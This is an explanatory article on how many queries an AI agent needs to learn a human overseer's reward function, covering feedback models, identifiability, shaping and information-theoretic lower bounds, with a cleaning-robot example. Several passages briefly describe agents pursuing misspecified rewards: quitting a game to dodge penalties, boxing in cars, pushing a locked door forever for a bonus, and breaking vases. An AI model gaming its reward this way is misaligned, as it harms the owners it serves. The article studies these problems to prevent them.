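# How many questions an AI must ask its human overseers to learn the right reward

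## What the agent does not know and what it can ask

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which an AI agent works out what people want by watching them and asking them questions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer instead writes a reward function, which attaches a number to each thing the agent can do in each situation, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers often get this function wrong. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) mention agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) imagine a self-driving car that earns its reward for parallel parking but boxes in the neighbouring cars.

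An agent can guard against pursuing the wrong reward by treating the reward function as unknown. It starts with a list of N candidates, called reward hypotheses, and puts questions, called queries, to an overseer, the person whose wishes count. Answering queries takes up the overseer's time, and acting on the wrong hypothesis loses value. An agent that never asks takes up none of the overseer's time but may lose a great deal of value. Theorists have tried to work out how far both the time and the lost value can be reduced.

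### A cleaning assistant with eight hypotheses

Take a robot that cleans a house. The usual description of its situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). This consists of a set of states (where the robot stands, what lies on the floor), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, possibly at random. A robot that follows a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

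R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 5 in three successive steps give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. If the robot knew R, it would only need to compute such a policy. The computation might be hard, but the owner of the house could not help with it.

Suppose the robot knows everything on that list except R, and has eight hypotheses about R. In version A, the hypotheses are the possible combinations of answers to three yes/no questions: whether the owner lets the robot recycle old newspapers, move the papers on the desk, and go into the bedroom. Knowing one answer doesn't help the robot predict the others, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In version B, the owner wants to keep exactly one of eight objects on a shelf, among them a concert ticket, a stopped watch and a jam jar.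 Under each hypothesis, a different object is the one the robot must not throw away. N is 8 in both versions, but the robot will need to ask a different number of questions in each.

The robot may consider some hypotheses more likely than others from the start. A prior gives each hypothesis a probability before the owner answers any questions, and a posterior gives the probabilities afterwards. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the owner's answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose each of the eight hypotheses in version A has a prior of 1/8, and the owner, who answers wrongly one time in ten, tells the robot that it may get rid of the newspapers. The four hypotheses that allow this rise to 0.225 each, and the other four fall to 0.025 each rather than to zero, because she might have misspoken.

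Some of the theory uses no prior. Amin and colleagues assume only that the true reward lies in a set the agent knows. The Bayesian approach gives sharper answers when the prior is right, but the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) warns that the agent may not fully know the true prior, and that assuming nature drew the problem from any known distribution can be very idealised.

### Labels, comparisons and demonstrations

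The robot can ask for three sorts of thing. A label is a verdict on a single option: "Is it all right to throw this receipt away?" For a comparison, the robot shows the owner two options, often two short recordings of behaviour, and she picks the one she prefers. A demonstration is the owner doing the job herself while the robot watches. (Much of the literature, the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues included, uses "label" for the answer to any query whatever. The narrower sense is handier for counting.)

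Ratings and comparisons differ in how much they demand of the overseer and how much information they provide. An overseer who gives ratings one at a time has nothing to measure them against and must keep her standard consistent from day to day. A comparison lets her judge one option against another, which is why people generally find comparisons easier, but each one carries little information. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which models trained on comparisons attributed the reward to noise, partly because each answer contained so little information.

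Demonstrations carry far more information. In the setting that Amin and colleagues study, one demonstration reveals how much time an optimal policy spends in each state of a task, and an owner who clears a shelf in front of the robot has shown her wishes about every object on it. But she has to be able to do the job well, and people often do a job differently from how they would like a machine to do it. Several reward functions can also fit the same demonstration. When two or more hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed, the problem is called reward ambiguity, and it can remain even after the agent has watched many demonstrations.

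Kaufmann and colleagues consider it impractical in most cases for the owner to replace the reward function by scoring every action as it happens. She would have to supply consistent numbers at least once per episode, and learning would pause until she did. Researchers therefore let the agent learn from a modest number of queries, which the overseer can answer at her own pace. The agent picks these queries by active learning, which means it looks for the questions whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most.

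### How an answer depends on the reward

An answer is evidence about the reward only if the agent has some idea of how the one depends on the other. That idea is the feedback model. The ten-per-cent slip rate above was a crude one. For comparisons the prevalent choice is the Bradley–Terry model, on which the overseer prefers option x to option y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y) − R(x))).

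Suppose that by the owner's standard a quick clean has a return of 2 and a thorough one has a return of 3. She then picks the thorough clean with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so roughly one time in four she picks the clean she values less. If the returns were equal, she would pick each half the time. If they differed by 3, she would pick the better one about 95% of the time.

The formula depends only on the difference in reward between the two options, so adding the same amount to both does not change the probabilities. The scale of the rewards also measures how reliable the overseer is, so doubling every reward raises the 73% to 88%. There are reasons to doubt that people really answer as the formula predicts.

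Given a feedback model, one can calculate how fast answers separate two hypotheses. Let p be the distribution of answers to a query under the first hypothesis and q the distribution under the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) between them is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over the possible answers x. In words: for each answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under p than under q, then average these logarithms with p's probabilities as weights. If p is the truth, this is the average amount by which one answer raises the log-odds of the first hypothesis against the second. For a query with two possible answers, where p and q now stand for the probability of the first answer under each hypothesis, the formula becomes, as in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012),

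kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Under one hypothesis, the thorough clean has a reward 1 higher than the quick clean. Under a second it is 1 lower, and under a third the owner has no preference. The chance that she picks the thorough clean is then 0.73, 0.27 and 0.5 respectively. If the first hypothesis is true, its divergence per answer is 0.46 from the second and only 0.11 from the third. These divergences add up over independent answers, so ten answers, starting from even odds, typically favour the first hypothesis by about 100 to 1 over the second but only 3 to 1 over the third.

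This quantity is the information per query, κ. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two hypotheses predict the same distribution of answers. It is not a true distance, because it depends on which hypothesis is taken as the truth. With the third hypothesis as the truth and the first as its rival, 0.11 becomes 0.12. If κ is zero for a query, the robot learns nothing about which of the two is right, however often it repeats that query. Two hypotheses are identifiable when some available query gives them different distributions of answers.

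### Three goals

The number of questions the agent must ask depends on its goal, and reward learning researchers have at least three different goals in mind.

The most demanding goal is to identify the true reward. In version A, the agent must settle all three questions, whether or not they ever come up.

A robot might aim for a good policy instead of identifying the reward function. If the bedroom door stays locked, the owner's wishes about the bedroom don't affect what the robot should do, so it can clean perfectly without knowing which of two hypotheses about the reward is correct. Amin and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the agent faces the same task repeatedly. It can behave optimally by copying one demonstration each time, although infinitely many reward functions remain possible. They call identifying the reward function the "far stronger" objective, because an agent that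 achieves it can also handle new tasks, such as cleaning the bedroom if someone unlocks it.

Neither of these goals takes account of what happens along the way. A robot that practised on the owner's belongings for a month might finish with an excellent policy and very few belongings. The third goal, low regret, counts the damage. Regret is the total value lost over T rounds compared with some benchmark, usually the best choice in each round. Its simplest home is the multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and K actions of unknown average reward, where Koehler (2026), in *Lecture 4*, writes it as

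regret = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), summed over t = 1, …, T,

with μ* the average reward of the best action and μ(aₜ) that of the action chosen in round t. If the best way of cleaning is worth 3 a day, and the robot spends its first ten days on one worth 2, its regret is 10 and will never go down again, however well it cleans afterwards. (The owner's time does not appear in this sum unless somebody puts a price on it.)

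An algorithm with low regret also yields a good policy. If its regret over T rounds is at most f(T), then picking one of its T choices at random and sticking to it loses at most f(T)/T per round on average. An agent graded only on its final choice can often find a good one with much less experience than this bound suggests, because it can try choices that lose a lot of reward while it learns. It can therefore end with a good policy despite high regret, as the month of practice shows.

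### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the worst case

The query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of queries with which any method can reach a stated accuracy, with a probability of failure of at most δ. An upper bound on it comes from describing an algorithm and proving that it never needs more than that many queries. A lower bound is a claim that every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet, needs at least that many.

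Suppose the robot repeats one comparison to decide between two hypotheses. The owner picks the thorough clean with probability (1 + ε)/2 under the first and 1/2 under the second, and the robot wants to be right 99% of the time whichever is true. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* uses KL divergence to prove that any rule needs more than 1/(4ε²) answers when ε is small. For ε = 0.1, which means 55% against 50%, that is more than 25 answers. This bound is far too low. The obvious rule, which is to check whether the share of answers favoring the thorough clean is above or below 52.5%, needs about 2,200. But the bound grows at the right rate, since halving ε quadruples both figures.

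Most lower bounds are also worst-case bounds, which means that for any algorithm there is some problem on which it does badly. The same algorithm can still do well on other problems. A robot programmed to treat the concert ticket as the object that must stay needs no questions in version B if the ticket happens to be the right object, but it fails in the other seven cases. For bandits, Koehler states a worst-case regret of at least c√(KT) for any algorithm, where c is a fixed positive constant, and an upper bound of order √(KT log T) for a standard algorithm known as UCB1. With eight actions and 10,000 rounds, the two expressions are about 283 and 858, leaving constants aside. The bounds are close enough to show that no algorithm can have a worst-case regret that grows much more slowly than UCB1's.

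A worst-case bound can be too pessimistic if the problems that make it true rarely occur. An alternative is to average over a prior. Proofs of worst-case bounds often use an average too, because if every algorithm does badly on average over some collection of problems, then each algorithm must do badly on at least one of them.

A lower bound shows a designer the minimum number of answers any algorithm needs. A better rule may reduce the 2,200 answers needed to separate 55% from 50%, but the number will still quadruple each time the gap halves. Larger reductions require changing the problem, for example by accepting a higher error rate or finding a better question. If the robot can find a comparison that the owner answers one way 73% of the time under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, the majority of 23 answers is right 99% of the time.

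## Which reward hypotheses answers can tell apart

A robot can save its owner a lot of time by finding a better question, but for some pairs of reward hypotheses none exists, because κ is zero for every available query.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) models a source of data as a function f. This function takes the true reward function and returns everything the robot could learn from unlimited data of that kind, such as the owner's complete ranking of trajectories. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can separate R₁ from R₂. Reward functions that share a value of f form an equivalence class, and the most the robot can learn from that data is which class contains the true reward function.

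Finding the class may be good enough. Let g be whatever the robot wants to work out from the reward, such as the set of optimal policies. If any two rewards with the same f also have the same g, the robot can pick any member of the class and lose nothing. An ambiguity does harm only when two rewards in one class lead to different behaviour. (All of this assumes that the robot has the right feedback model and as many answers as it likes, so real data leave at least this much open.)

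### Constants, scaling and shaping

The simplest ambiguity is an added constant. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in that one gives 5 more reward at every step. If the robot never stops working and γ = 0.9, every trajectory's return is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 higher under that hypothesis. The ranking of trajectories and the Bradley–Terry probabilities stay the same, so answers can't reveal the constant, but the robot doesn't need it to choose the best trajectory.

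Adding a constant to the reward for each step can change what the robot does if it can end the episode. If each step of tidying has a reward of −1 and switching itself off gives the robot 0 from then on, it switches itself off. If we add 5 to each step of tidying, the reward becomes 4 and the robot tidies forever. So an added constant is harmless only when all trajectories have the same length.

Positive scaling is another standard ambiguity, because doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged. The scale matters, however, when the robot adds the learned reward to another reward. Suppose the robot learns a reward of −1 for each hour of vacuuming, because the owner dislikes the noise, and the designer adds a reward of 1.5 per hour. The total is 0.5, so the robot vacuums. If it had learned the doubled value, −2, the total would be −0.5 and it would not vacuum.

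The least obvious of the standard ambiguities is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state (and 0 to any state that ends the episode), and define a new reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows s. Suppose the house has only a hall and a kitchen, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 0 for the hall and 10 for the kitchen. Walking into the kitchen now has a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Walking out has a penalty of 10, and each step spent in the kitchen has a penalty of 1. The new reward looks like that of an owner who loves to see her robot enter the kitchen and can't stand to see it there.

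The robot behaves the same way as before. A round trip from the hall changes the return by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Going in and staying forever changes it by 9 − 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 0. In general, the potentials of the states along the way cancel, and the return of an endless trajectory changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The robot can't choose where it starts, so its preferences among policies don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the transformation in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies.

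So no demonstration can separate R from R′, and neither can a comparison of two complete trajectories that start in the same place. Comparing short clips can separate them. A clip in which the robot enters the kitchen has a return 9 higher under R′ than under R, while a clip in which it stays in the hall has the same return under both. An owner who judged each clip only by the reward inside it would answer differently under R′ than under R.

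### When the house changes

Shaping is also safe in a new environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same and the robot credits each bonus to the move that actually took place. But the robot may not know which part of a move the bonus belongs to. In the old house, the action "go to the kitchen" always took it to the kitchen, so it might have attached the bonus of 9 to the action alone. If the owner then locks the kitchen door, such a robot will push at the door, stay in the hall, collect 9, and push again. Pushing forever is worth 90, so the robot will not do any cleaning worth less than that.

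Chance outcomes cause a similar problem. Suppose dusting a vase breaks it one time in ten. One hypothesis gives a reward of 1 for a vase that survives and −9 for one that breaks. A rival hypothesis gives −1 for a vase that survives and 9 for one that breaks. Under both, dusting has an average reward of 0:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0 and 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0.

An optimal policy depends only on the average reward, so no demonstration in this house shows whether the owner likes broken vases. Suppose the duster then wears out and breaks half of what it touches. Dusting is now worth 4 if the owner likes broken vases and −4 if not, so a robot that wrongly assumes the owner likes them will dust and break half the vases it touches.

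Skalse and colleagues prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large. If an action has different outcome probabilities in the new environment, then for any chosen average reward, some reward function fits all the old demonstrations and gives the action that average in the new environment. The proof needs only two equations per action, one that fixes the average under the old probabilities and one that fixes it under the new. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

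A designer can rule this out by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on what happens next. But that assumes the owner doesn't care whether the vase breaks, unless the robot tracks "broken vase" as a state. It seems better to show the owner recordings of both outcomes and ask which she prefers.

Amin and colleagues show that if the robot could watch the owner in every possible environment, almost no ambiguity about the reward would remain. In their setting, the reward θ depends only on the state. Each task has its own environment and known reward R, and the owner acts optimally for θ + R. They call two rewards θ and θ′ behaviourally equivalent if θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies in every such task, and prove that this happens exactly when θ and θ′ differ by a constant.

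To prove this, first suppose that θ is θ′ plus a constant c. With returns normalised (multiplied by 1 − γ), a policy's value is the average reward of the states it visits, weighted by the discounted share of time it spends in each. These shares add up to 1, so every policy's value is exactly c higher under θ than under θ′, and the same policies are optimal under both.

If the difference between θ and θ′ is not constant, some task separates the two rewards. Let the task reward be R = −θ′. Every state then has a reward of 0 under θ′ + R, so every policy is optimal. Under θ + R, the reward in each state is θ − θ′, which must be lower in some state i than in some other state j. Suppose the robot can never leave j, and in i it can either stay or go to j. Staying in i is then optimal under θ′ + R but not under θ + R.

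Scaling θ can change behaviour here because the task reward, such as the 1.5 for an hour of vacuuming, is a fixed amount against which θ is measured. If every task reward were zero, doubling θ would never change anybody's behaviour.

The proof relies on being able to build any environment. Amin and colleagues point out that in one fixed environment, some features of the reward may never show up, even if the agent can set any task reward. For example, if the robot has to spend a third of its time in the charging dock whatever else it does, the owner's preferred policy in that house will not reveal how she feels about time in the dock. Not knowing this does no harm while the dock time is unavoidable, but it could matter once a better battery makes that time optional.

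### Two environments can be enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that observations of an owner in two environments, rather than every possible one, often suffice to learn her reward. They assume that she acts imperfectly, maximising her reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. The bonus is λ times the entropy of her choice of action, which measures how evenly she spreads her choices. She therefore tries every action sometimes and better actions more often, so the robot can learn from how often she takes each one. They also assume that the robot knows λ.

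Even so, one environment doesn't settle the reward. Let π(a|s) be the probability that she takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) the probability that s′ follows. Then for any function v on the states, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

(with the sum running over s′) produces exactly the behaviour the robot saw. Here v(s) is the total value she expects from state s onwards, and her behaviour in a single environment puts no limits on it. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the robot must find nk rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. In the house with a hall and a kitchen and two actions in each, the robot must find four rewards from two independent numbers.

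The robot can't tell whether the owner walks to the kitchen because she likes the walk or because of what she can do there. A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor can settle this. If one demonstrator cares nothing for the future (γ = 0), her choices in the hall show how she ranks walking against staying for their own sake, and her choices in the kitchen show how she ranks the actions available there, but nothing she does shows whether the kitchen is better than the hall. A patient demonstrator will put up with an unpleasant walk if the kitchen is good enough, and the difference between the two women's behaviour shows how good it is.

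Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators fix the reward up to an added constant if their environments or discount factors differ enough. Write T̃ and γ̃ for the second environment's transition probabilities and discount factor. The precise condition is that the equations

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′), for every s and a,

have no solution except those in which w or w̃ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same new reward. There is one equation for every pair of state and action, against two unknowns for every state, so environments with many varied actions will usually pass. *Identifiability and generalizability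 from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three demonstrators, and to two who share an environment and differ only in their discount factors.

It is hard to find two people who want exactly the same thing and discount the future at different, known rates. Watching one person in two houses is more realistic, but if the houses are nearly alike, the equations are nearly unsolvable. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated behaviour can then cause large errors in the inferred reward.

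A single environment can also be enough if the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues give a test for environments without chance. Two states are linked if the robot can reach either one in a single step from the same state. The robot can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when these links connect all the states. A robot that must alternate between cleaning and charging fails the test. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every cleaning state and subtracting 1 from that of every charging state does not change the robot's behavior, because the loss of 1 comes one step after the gain and is discounted to 0.9.

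### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out the equivalence classes for many kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each from one fixed environment. Below, "noisy" means that the chance of an error follows the logistic formula, or its equivalent for several actions, with a known noise level. "Moving reward between outcomes" means changing the reward as in the vase example.

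| What the robot observes | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Which actions are optimal in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including scaling, shaping and moving reward between outcomes |
| How often a noisy demonstrator takes each action in every state | Shaping; moving reward between outcomes |
| The exact return of each complete trajectory | Shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state; rewards in places the robot can't reach |
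| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards in places the robot can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of short clips | Rewards for moves that can't happen |
| Noise-free comparisons of short clips | Scaling; rewards for moves that can't happen; in some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in order and keeps zero at zero |
| Noise-free comparisons of gambles over complete trajectories | Scaling; shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards in places the robot can't reach |

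Any of these except noise-free comparisons of clips is enough for a robot that will stay in the same house and only needs an optimal policy.

Combining two kinds of data helps if each can tell apart reward hypotheses that the other can't. Exact returns, unlike demonstrations, show when reward has moved between outcomes. But Skalse and colleagues find that, when the environment is fixed, most kinds of data leave much the same hypotheses indistinguishable, and they suggest collecting data from several environments instead. This fits what Amin and Cao and their colleagues found.

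### Learning how much, as well as which

If the owner never makes mistakes, the robot learns from a comparison only which of two outcomes she prefers, not how strongly. Suppose she likes a dusted vase best, then a dusty one, then a broken one. The rewards might be 1, 0 and −5, or 1, 0 and −20. Both hypotheses predict the same answer to every comparison between two of these outcomes. But if dusting has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase, its expected reward is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 under the second. Leaving the vase dusty is worth 0 under both, so the robot can't tell from her answers whether to dust.

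The AI can find out by asking a question whose answer depends on the size of the penalty. It could show its owner a recording in which nine vases survive the dusting and one breaks, and ask if she would rather it had done nothing. Or it could ask directly whether she would accept a given risk of breakage. An owner with a reward of −5 for a broken vase will accept any risk below about 17%, and one with −20 any risk below about 5%, so one question about a 10% risk tells them apart. Both owners would accept a risk of 0% and refuse a risk of 100%, so those questions have a κ of zero.

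People face such gambles every day, and Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study how much an observer can learn by watching them. In one example, an emergency room doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 1 − c. Laidlaw and Russell show that the losses for all four combinations of decision and truth can be reduced to this one number. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c), so the best rule is to treat whenever q is at least c. The observer is assumed to know q for each patient, and infers c by looking for the value of q at which the doctor starts treating.

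Let each new patient have a probability of at least p_c × ε of falling within ε above the threshold, and the same for falling within ε below it. Then with probability at least 1 − δ the observer's estimate of c is within ε of the truth after

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions. The reason is that the estimate can be off by more than ε only if no patient fell just above the threshold or none fell just below it. The chance that m patients all miss one of these windows is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−p_c ε m), and there are two windows. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that p_c = 1, the observer needs 106 decisions to get within 0.05 of c with 99% confidence. If borderline patients are ten times rarer, it needs about 1,060.

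Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do much better. For any method, there is a problem on which it fails more than a fraction δ of the time unless it is given at least ln(1/(2δ)) / (8p_c ε) decisions. This minimum is about 10 in the case that needed 106. The constants differ, but both formulas depend on p_c and ε in the same way.

Without uncertainty, q is always 0 or 1, so every doctor treats the patients who are having heart attacks and sends the others home, whatever her c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this case, for any method of estimating c and any ε below 1/4, there is some value of c for which the estimate is off by at least ε with probability at least one half, however many decisions the method sees. Similarly, nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test for a dangerous disease came back negative, so that decision reveals nothing about how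 a person weighs freedom against public health. People who weigh these differently would disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller who has symptoms but no test result.

These results hold for a person who minimises expected loss. People often fail to do this, but Laidlaw and Russell extend the results to someone who ignores part of the evidence. The observer must also know how likely each patient was to be ill. The results suggest that a designer who can choose the queries should ask about cases where a reasonable person might decide either way.

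### What the owner's mistakes reveal

An owner who makes mistakes can also reveal how strongly she prefers one thing to another. If her mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the robot can turn the frequency of her answers back into a difference in reward:

R(x) − R(y) = ln( P / (1 − P) ),

where P is the share of the time she picks x. Comparing a clip with an empty clip, whose return is zero, even gives the clip's return outright. This is why the table has the odd result that noisy comparisons of clips leave less open than noise-free ones do.

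The extra information depends entirely on the formula for her mistakes. Suppose her true rewards for the dusted, dusty and broken vase are 1, 0 and −20, and she has a 10% chance of answering any question wrongly, however much is at stake. She then picks the dusted vase over the dusty one 90% of the time, and the dusty one over the broken one 90% of the time. These answers show only the order of the rewards, but a robot that trusts the logistic formula infers that both gaps between them are ln 9, or about 2.2. If dusting has a 10% chance of breaking the vase, the robot calculates that dusting is worth 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76 and starts dusting, when the true value is −1.1.

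In this case the robot could notice that something is wrong, because she would also prefer the dusted vase to the broken one only 90% of the time, while the formula predicts nearly 99% for a gap of 4.4. But the robot can't detect a wrong noise level from her answers, because an owner who cares twice as much and is half as steady gives the same ones. If the robot has to weigh her wishes against a reward from somewhere else, as with the vacuuming, it needs to know how reliable she is.

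Even when the formula is right, large differences in reward are hard to measure. If an owner picks the better of two options 99.9% of the time, the reward gap between them is 6.9, and if the owner picks it 99.99% of the time, the gap is 9.2. These two hypotheses are identifiable, but when the smaller gap is the true one, κ is only about 0.0014, and the robot typically needs some 3,300 answers before the odds in favor of that gap reach 100 to 1.

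## The least number of queries, from information theory

As long as κ is above zero for some query, the robot can eventually tell two hypotheses apart. The number of queries it needs depends on how many hypotheses there are, how reliable the owner's answers are, and how sure the robot has to be. From these three quantities, information theory gives a lower bound on the number of queries that applies to every method.

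### Counting the candidates

Suppose first that the owner never makes a mistake. Each yes/no question splits the remaining hypotheses into those that predict a yes and those that predict a no, and her answer eliminates one of the two groups. In the worst case the larger group survives, which contains at least half of the hypotheses. After q questions, at least N/2^q hypotheses can therefore remain, and the robot is finished only when this number has fallen to 1. So it needs at least

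q ≥ log₂ N

questions. In version A of the cleaning problem, with eight hypotheses, the minimum is 3, and the robot meets it by asking about the newspapers, the desk and the bedroom. Two questions could never be enough, because two answers form only four patterns.

The minimum number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so it is only 20 for a million hypotheses. A long list of hypotheses therefore isn't a problem in itself, but 20 questions are enough only if the robot can keep finding ones that split the remaining hypotheses about evenly.

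Questions with more than two possible answers can eliminate hypotheses faster. If the owner ranks five objects, she can give 120 different answers, so one ranking can provide at most as much information as log₂ 120, or about 6.9, yes/no questions.

A robot with a prior may also need fewer questions on average. In *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, Naghshvar and Javidi (2012) describe a general way to get lower bounds on the average number of queries. They choose a measure of uncertainty, then divide the total reduction needed by the largest average reduction a single query can achieve. The usual measure is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, Σ ρᵢ log₂(1/ρᵢ), where ρᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i. Eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits, and a yes/no answer removes at most 1 bit on average.

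Suppose the robot is already 90% sure of each of the three answers in version A. The entropy is only 1.4 bits, and the robot can start by asking "Am I right about all three?" The owner says yes 73% of the time, and the robot then needs no more questions. The best scheme of this sort takes 1.6 questions on average, although it can take five.

### Two hypotheses and an unreliable owner

If the owner sometimes makes mistakes, her answers no longer rule out any hypothesis with certainty. Suppose two hypotheses are left, and the robot must name the right one with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever it is. It may choose each question based on earlier answers and may stop at any time. Let τ be the number of questions it asks. Proving a lower bound on the average of τ takes two steps.

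Suppose the robot keeps a score, the log-odds of the first hypothesis against the second, starting from even odds. If the first hypothesis is true, each answer raises the score on average by the KL divergence between the answer's distributions under the two hypotheses. Choosing a question doesn't change the score, because the choice depends only on the earlier answers (and perhaps a coin toss) and not on which hypothesis is true. So, by the chain rule, the KL divergence between the two distributions of complete transcripts is the sum of the expected divergences of the separate answers. If κ is the largest divergence of any available question, this sum is at most κ times the average number of questions, E[τ]. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) shows that the sum is exact for any stopping rule with a finite average stopping time.

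In the second step, the robot turns the transcript into a verdict. Nobody can tell the hypotheses apart better from the verdict than from the transcript that produced it, so the divergence can only shrink. The verdict is "the first" with probability at least 1 − δ if the first hypothesis is true and at most δ if the second is. Two such distributions have a divergence of at least kl(1 − δ, δ), which by symmetry equals kl(δ, 1 − δ). Putting the steps together,

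E[τ] ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) / κ, where kl(δ, 1 − δ) = (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ).

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, prove a general version of this inequality for methods that choose among several sources of noisy data. They also note that kl(δ, 1 − δ) is at least ln(1/(2.4δ)), which makes it easy to see how the bound depends on δ.

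The numerator measures how sure the robot has to be. It is 2.65 for an error rate of 5%, 4.50 for 1% and 6.89 for 0.1%, so each tenfold cut in the error rate adds roughly the same number of questions.

The denominator measures how good the questions are. Suppose the owner gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + ε. She then says yes with probability 1/2 + ε under one hypothesis and 1/2 − ε under the other, and the formula for KL divergence becomes

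κ = 2ε ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)) = 4ε · atanh(2ε),

where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, uses this formula to bound what an agent can learn from pairwise comparisons. When ε is small, κ is about 8ε², so the bound again quadruples each time ε halves.

With δ = 0.05, an owner who is right 90% of the time gives ε = 0.4 and κ = 1.76, so the robot needs at least 2.65/1.76 = 1.5 questions on average. If she is right 60% of the time, κ falls to 0.081 and the minimum rises to 33. At 52.5%, the minimum is 530.

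To distinguish answers of 55% from answers of 50% with 99% certainty, the same bound gives about 900 queries. The obvious rule needs 2,200, so this is a much closer estimate than the earlier 25.

### Stopping when the answers are clear enough

Much of the difference between 900 and 2,200 comes from deciding in advance how many questions to ask. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester keeps the running score described above and stops as soon as it is far enough above or below zero. When every answer is equally reliable, the tester stops once one answer leads the other by a fixed number. Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates.

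The next table compares the lower bound with two rules that a robot could follow, each with an error rate of at most 5%.

| How often the owner is right | Lower bound on the average | Stopping at a fixed lead, on average | Majority of a fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | 2.4 (lead of 2) | 3 |
| 60% | 33 | 37 (lead of 8) | 67 |
| 52.5% | 530 | 543 (lead of 30) | about 1,080 |

The sequential rule comes close to the bound but doesn't reach it, because the lead has to be a whole number. Suppose the owner is right 60% of the time and the robot needs an error rate of at most 5%. A lead of 7 gives an error rate of 5.5%, so the robot has to use a lead of 8, which gives 3.8%. With 3.8% in place of 5%, the bound rises from 33 questions to 37, exactly the number that the rule asks. The rule loses nothing when it reduces the transcript to a verdict, because the final score can only take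 two values, one for each verdict.

Balsubramani finds something similar in real data. When Wald's test uses more observations than the classical limit, most of the excess usually comes from the difference between the error rates the tester promised and the test's actual error rates. On items from a national science assessment, a bound that uses the actual error rates is much closer to the measured number of observations.

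Asking a fixed number of questions takes about twice as many in the last two rows of the table, and the difference grows as δ shrinks. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier work it out for two sources of normally distributed data whose averages are known except for which is which. The sequential test needs about 2σ² ln(1/δ)/(μ₁ − μ₂)² observations, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages and σ² is the variance, and the best test of fixed size needs four times as many. A sequential robot saves this effort because it stops early whenever the first answers happen to agree. (On an unlucky day it will ask many more questions than the average, and the owner may not be pleased.)

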